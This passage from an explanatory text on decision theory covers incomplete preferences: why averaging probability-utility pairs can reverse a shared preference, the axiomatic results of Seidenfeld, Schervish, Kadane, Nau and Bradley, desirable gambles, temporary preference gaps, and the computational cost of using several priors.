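| Tom | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Both prefer the raffle ticket, and so does a single agent whose set contains just these two pairs.

An agent's preferences can depend on which probabilities go with which utilities. Nau (2006) notes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that analysts often assess the two separately and then allow every combination. Here that would add a pair with a probability of 0.9 and a utility of 0.9, which gives the ski ticket an expected utility of 0.81. The agent would then have a preference gap between the tickets, although the raffle ticket has the higher expected utility under both of its original pairs.

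### Why an average can overturn a shared preference

Mia and Tom might try to settle their differences by averaging their probabilities and utilities. This gives the home team a 0.5 probability of winning and skiing a utility of 0.5, so the ski ticket has an expected utility of 0.25. They would then choose the ski ticket, which neither of them wanted. Mia rejected it because she dislikes skiing, and Tom because he expected the home team to lose, but averaging weakens both objections.

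Unequal weights don't solve the problem. If Mia's numbers have weight w and Tom's have weight 1 − w, the ski ticket is worth

(0.1 + 0.8w) · (0.9 − 0.8w) = 0.09 + 0.64 · w · (1 − w).

This is above 0.09 unless one person has all the weight, so with any other weights, some raffle ticket would be worth more than the ski ticket to both people but less on the average.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a general version of this in 1989. Suppose two expected-utility maximisers have different probabilities and different utilities, but agree that some prize is better than another. Then their own two probability–utility pairs are the only ones that respect every strict preference they share.

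To check this for Mia and Tom, let p be a compromise probability that the home team wins, and let u be a compromise utility for skiing.

- Both value the ski ticket at 0.09. They prefer any larger chance of the beach holiday to it, and prefer it to any smaller chance. To respect all these preferences, the compromise must have p · u = 0.09.
- Now consider a coin toss between a beach holiday if the home team wins and a skiing holiday whoever wins. Mia values it at ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5, and Tom at ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.5. The compromise must therefore have p + u = 1.

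Only Mia's numbers and Tom's numbers satisfy both equations.

An agent with preference gaps may want to fill them by averaging the pairs of probability and utility functions that represent its preferences. If the pairs differ only in their utilities or only in their probabilities, the average preserves every preference that all the pairs support. If they differ in both, the average may reverse a preference the agent already had. The agent can still fill the gaps by adopting one of its own pairs, but if it has only two, neither is a middle position.

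The result also affects E-admissibility, because the options it permits can depend on which of several equivalent sets we use. The natural repair was to add all weighted averages to the set, but when the set contains probability-utility pairs, this can change the preferences it represents. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane instead axiomatise the agent's choices from whole menus. If we treat these choices as basic, it is not a defect that two sets can agree on every pair of options and still permit different choices from a larger menu.

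### Dropping completeness from the Anscombe–Aumann axioms

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined lotteries with Savage's acts in 1963. In their theory, an act yields a lottery in each state. For example, an act might give an even chance of $10 or $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and a one-in-four chance of $5 and a three-in-four chance of $10 if they don't. Their axioms include von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, applied to these acts, and *state-independence*, roughly the requirement that a preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on the state in which the agent receives them. Preferences that satisfy the axioms determine a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

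Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, drop completeness, keep transitivity and independence for strict preferences, and modify continuity. They first set state-independence aside. The remaining axioms give a set of functions v(s, o), each assigning a value to receiving outcome o in state s. A probability–utility pair is the special case where v(s, o) = P(s) · u(o), but the axioms also allow functions that can't be written as such a product.

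Mia and Tom's case shows where such functions come from. Suppose we average their expected utilities for each act, instead of averaging their probabilities and utilities separately. If both prefer one act to another, so does this average. It gives the following values:

| | Home team wins | Home team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Beach holiday | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Skiing holiday | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Skiing divided by beach | 0.18 | 0.82 |

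If the beach holiday has a utility of 1 in both states, then each result has a probability of 0.5, and skiing has a utility of 0.18 if the home team wins and 0.82 if it loses. The utility of skiing is therefore *state-dependent*, although neither Mia nor Tom thinks the match affects how enjoyable skiing is. The difference arises because Tom thinks a home defeat much more likely than Mia does, so his taste for skiing dominates the average in that state.

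Restoring the state-independence axiom doesn't remove these functions, because, as Nau proves, the axiom requires only that the set contain at least one genuine probability–utility pair. The axiom transfers preferences between lotteries from one state to another, so it has little effect if the agent has few such preferences. In Nau's example, with three states and three prizes, every genuine pair that fits the agent's stated preferences gives a particular act a value of at least about 0.564, but the axioms establish only that its value is at least 0.5.

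Suppose this agent has to choose between the act and a 54% chance of the best prize. It cannot consistently prefer the 54% chance, but the axioms don't require it to prefer the act. Seidenfeld suggests that if the axioms rule out one preference, the agent should adopt the opposite one. Nau replies that completeness was dropped to let an agent have neither preference. Nau instead strengthens the state-independence axiom so that it also covers preferences that survive when the agent mixes in lotteries that depend on the state. With this axiom, the genuine pairs alone determine the agent's preferences.

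Seidenfeld and colleagues obtain pairs whose utilities are only *almost* state-independent. To see why, suppose an agent with Mia's and Tom's pairs also comes to strictly prefer skiing to a 10% chance of the beach holiday, and a 90% chance of the beach holiday to skiing. Under Mia's pair, the agent would be indifferent in the first comparison, and under Tom's, in the second, so neither pair fits the agent's new preferences. Only averages of the two pairs do, and all of those have state-dependent utilities. But if an average gives Mia's pair nearly all the weight, its utilities are nearly state-independent.

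Even a genuine pair of probability and utility functions may not show what the agent believes. Suppose someone gives a home win a probability of ½ but would value every prize twice as much after one. They make the same choices as someone who gives it a probability of ⅔ and values the prizes equally whether or not the home team wins. Nau therefore regards the usual way of separating probability from utility as a convention that choices cannot test.

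### Bradley's imprecise agents

Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015 draft, published 2017) starts from preferences over propositions, as Jeffrey's theory does. Bradley considers standard Bayesian theory essentially correct for agents in "opinionated equilibrium", who have reached a judgement on everything relevant and thought through all the implications, but people are rarely in this state.

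Bradley lets preferences have gaps, but requires them to be *coherently extendable*, meaning that there is some way to fill the gaps that satisfies all the axioms for a complete agent. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C need not have compared A with C, but it must not prefer C to A. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Bradley proves that a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a desirability function, can represent such an agent. The theory needs no state-independence axiom, because "we go skiing and the home team wins" and "we go skiing and the home team loses" are separate propositions, each with its own desirability.

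It seems reasonable to require that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its preferences coherently, since an agent that can't has already made a mistake. But this may be hard to check, because preferences that look harmless one at a time can conflict when taken together.

### Desirable gambles

Instead of asking an agent to compare options, we can ask which gambles it would accept. A gamble is a list of gains and losses, one for each state, measured in units of utility. The theory of *desirable gambles* requires the agent to:

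- accept any gamble that might gain and cannot lose;
- reject any gamble that cannot gain;
- accept any positive multiple of a gamble it accepts; and
- accept the sum of any two gambles it accepts.

Suppose an agent accepts a gamble that gains 3 if the home team wins and loses 2 otherwise. An expected-utility maximiser would accept it only if its probability for a home win was at least 0.4. Suppose the agent also accepts a gamble that loses 1 if the home team wins and gains 4 otherwise, which a maximiser would accept only if that probability was at most 0.8. The agent's set of priors therefore runs from 0.4 to 0.8, although it has never stated a probability. The rules don't require it to accept an even-money bet on either result.

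Two gambles can be acceptable together even if neither is acceptable alone. Elga's two bets are an example, since together they guarantee $5.

*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) extends this theory to gaps in value by letting a gamble pay out in several kinds of prize. If Mia and Tom swap the ski ticket for the raffle ticket, they give up a skiing holiday if the home team wins, and gain a 15% chance of the beach holiday whoever wins. Preferring the raffle ticket means accepting this exchange. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that accepting exchanges under these rules is equivalent to having incomplete preferences that satisfy independence, provided some outcome is worse than all the others. Transitivity also holds, because exchanging C for B and then B for A adds up to exchanging C for A. Continuity is optional, so the theory can also describe agents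 with lexical priorities.

They also show that, for an agent with complete preferences, state-independence has the same mathematical form as the independence of two random events, which helps explain the trouble with averages. Suppose two coins have the same unknown bias, so that either each lands heads 90% of the time or each lands heads 10% of the time. The tosses are independent once we know the bias, but if we average over the two possibilities, one coin landing heads makes it more likely that the other will. In the same way, averaging Mia's and Tom's expected utilities makes the value of skiing depend on the result of the match.

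The rule about multiples is plausible only if payoffs are measured in utility. Someone might accept a coin toss to win $3 or lose $2, but not to win $3 million or lose $2 million. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) therefore expresses gambles in money and allows other rules for working out which gambles an agent must accept, given those it already accepts. The theory can then accommodate Allais's choices, so an agent can both lack a prior and violate independence. But weaker rules imply less about which gambles to accept, so the agent has to judge more of them individually.

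### Temporary and permanent gaps

An agent may have a preference gap because it hasn't finished thinking, or because no amount of thinking would produce a preference. Bradley compares two responses to a gap: making up one's mind, and using a decision rule that works without a complete ranking. The better response depends on how long the gap would last.

Suppose the law firm offers the would-be lawyer another week to decide, for $500. If she would learn during that week which career she prefers, it may be worth the money. If the gap in her preferences is permanent, she would be paying to remain undecided, and should instead choose an option that maximality permits.

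She may not know which kind of gap she has. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.6 to the gap being temporary. If it is, each evening of thought has an even chance of revealing her preference, and acting on that preference is worth 3 more than picking at random. Each evening of thought also has a disutility of 0.5. The first evening is worth 0.6 · ½ · 3 = 0.9, so she should spend it thinking. If she is still undecided afterwards, the probability that the gap is temporary falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and a second evening is worth 0.64, which is still more than 0.5. After two fruitless evenings the probability is about 0.27 and a third is worth only 0.41, so she should stop and pick.

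This calculation requires a probability that the gap will close and a utility for closing it. An agent that lacks both may do better to set a time limit.

Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down can also fail an agent who mistakes a temporary gap in her preferences for a permanent one. Suppose she gives up the legal job (A) for music (B), and then realises that she prefers law, even at the lower salary (A⁻). The policy still forbids A⁻, because it is worse than A, so it keeps her in a career she now likes less. The guarantees for such policies assume stable preferences, so she has reason to drop the policy once she has made up her mind. Until then, she has reason to favour whichever career is easier to leave.

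### The cost of using more than one prior

An agent saves effort by not forming an opinion, but this can make later choices harder to calculate. Suppose an agent must choose among ten acts, with four possible states. With one prior and one utility function, it multiplies a probability by a utility 40 times, adds the products for each act, and makes nine comparisons to find the largest total. Now suppose it has five priors and three utility functions and allows every combination, which makes 15 pairs.

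| Method | Multiplications | Comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prior, one utility function | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| Maxmin with five priors, one utility function | 200 | 49 | 249 |
| E-admissibility with 15 pairs | 600 | 135 | 735 |
| Maximality with 15 pairs | 600 | up to 675 | up to 1,275 |

For maxmin, the agent needs four comparisons to find each act's lowest value and nine more to choose between the acts. For E-admissibility, it finds the best act on each of the 15 probability–utility pairs. For maximality, it may have to compare all 45 pairs of acts on every probability–utility pair.

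If each step takes a second, the agent needs under a minute with one prior and one utility function, and up to 21 minutes with maximality. An agent that adopted a set of priors because it had little evidence may therefore not have time to use them.

The number of priors can also grow quickly. Suppose a machine has ten parts that fail independently, each with a probability between 1% and 5%. Using only the two extremes for each part gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 priors. With sets of pairs, standard methods for linear problems don't apply directly, because the average of two pairs in a set may not belong to it. In his three-state example, Nau had to solve 14 linear optimisation problems to confirm that the usual state-independence axiom added nothing, and needed nonlinear methods to find the figure of 0.564.

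An agent that is short of time and needs only one permissible option can pick any pair in its set and maximise expected utility on that pair, which takes 49 steps. Unless two acts tie for first place, the act it chooses satisfies both E-admissibility and maximality. This shortcut doesn't work for maxmin, because the agent has to know how badly each act could do before it can choose the safest.
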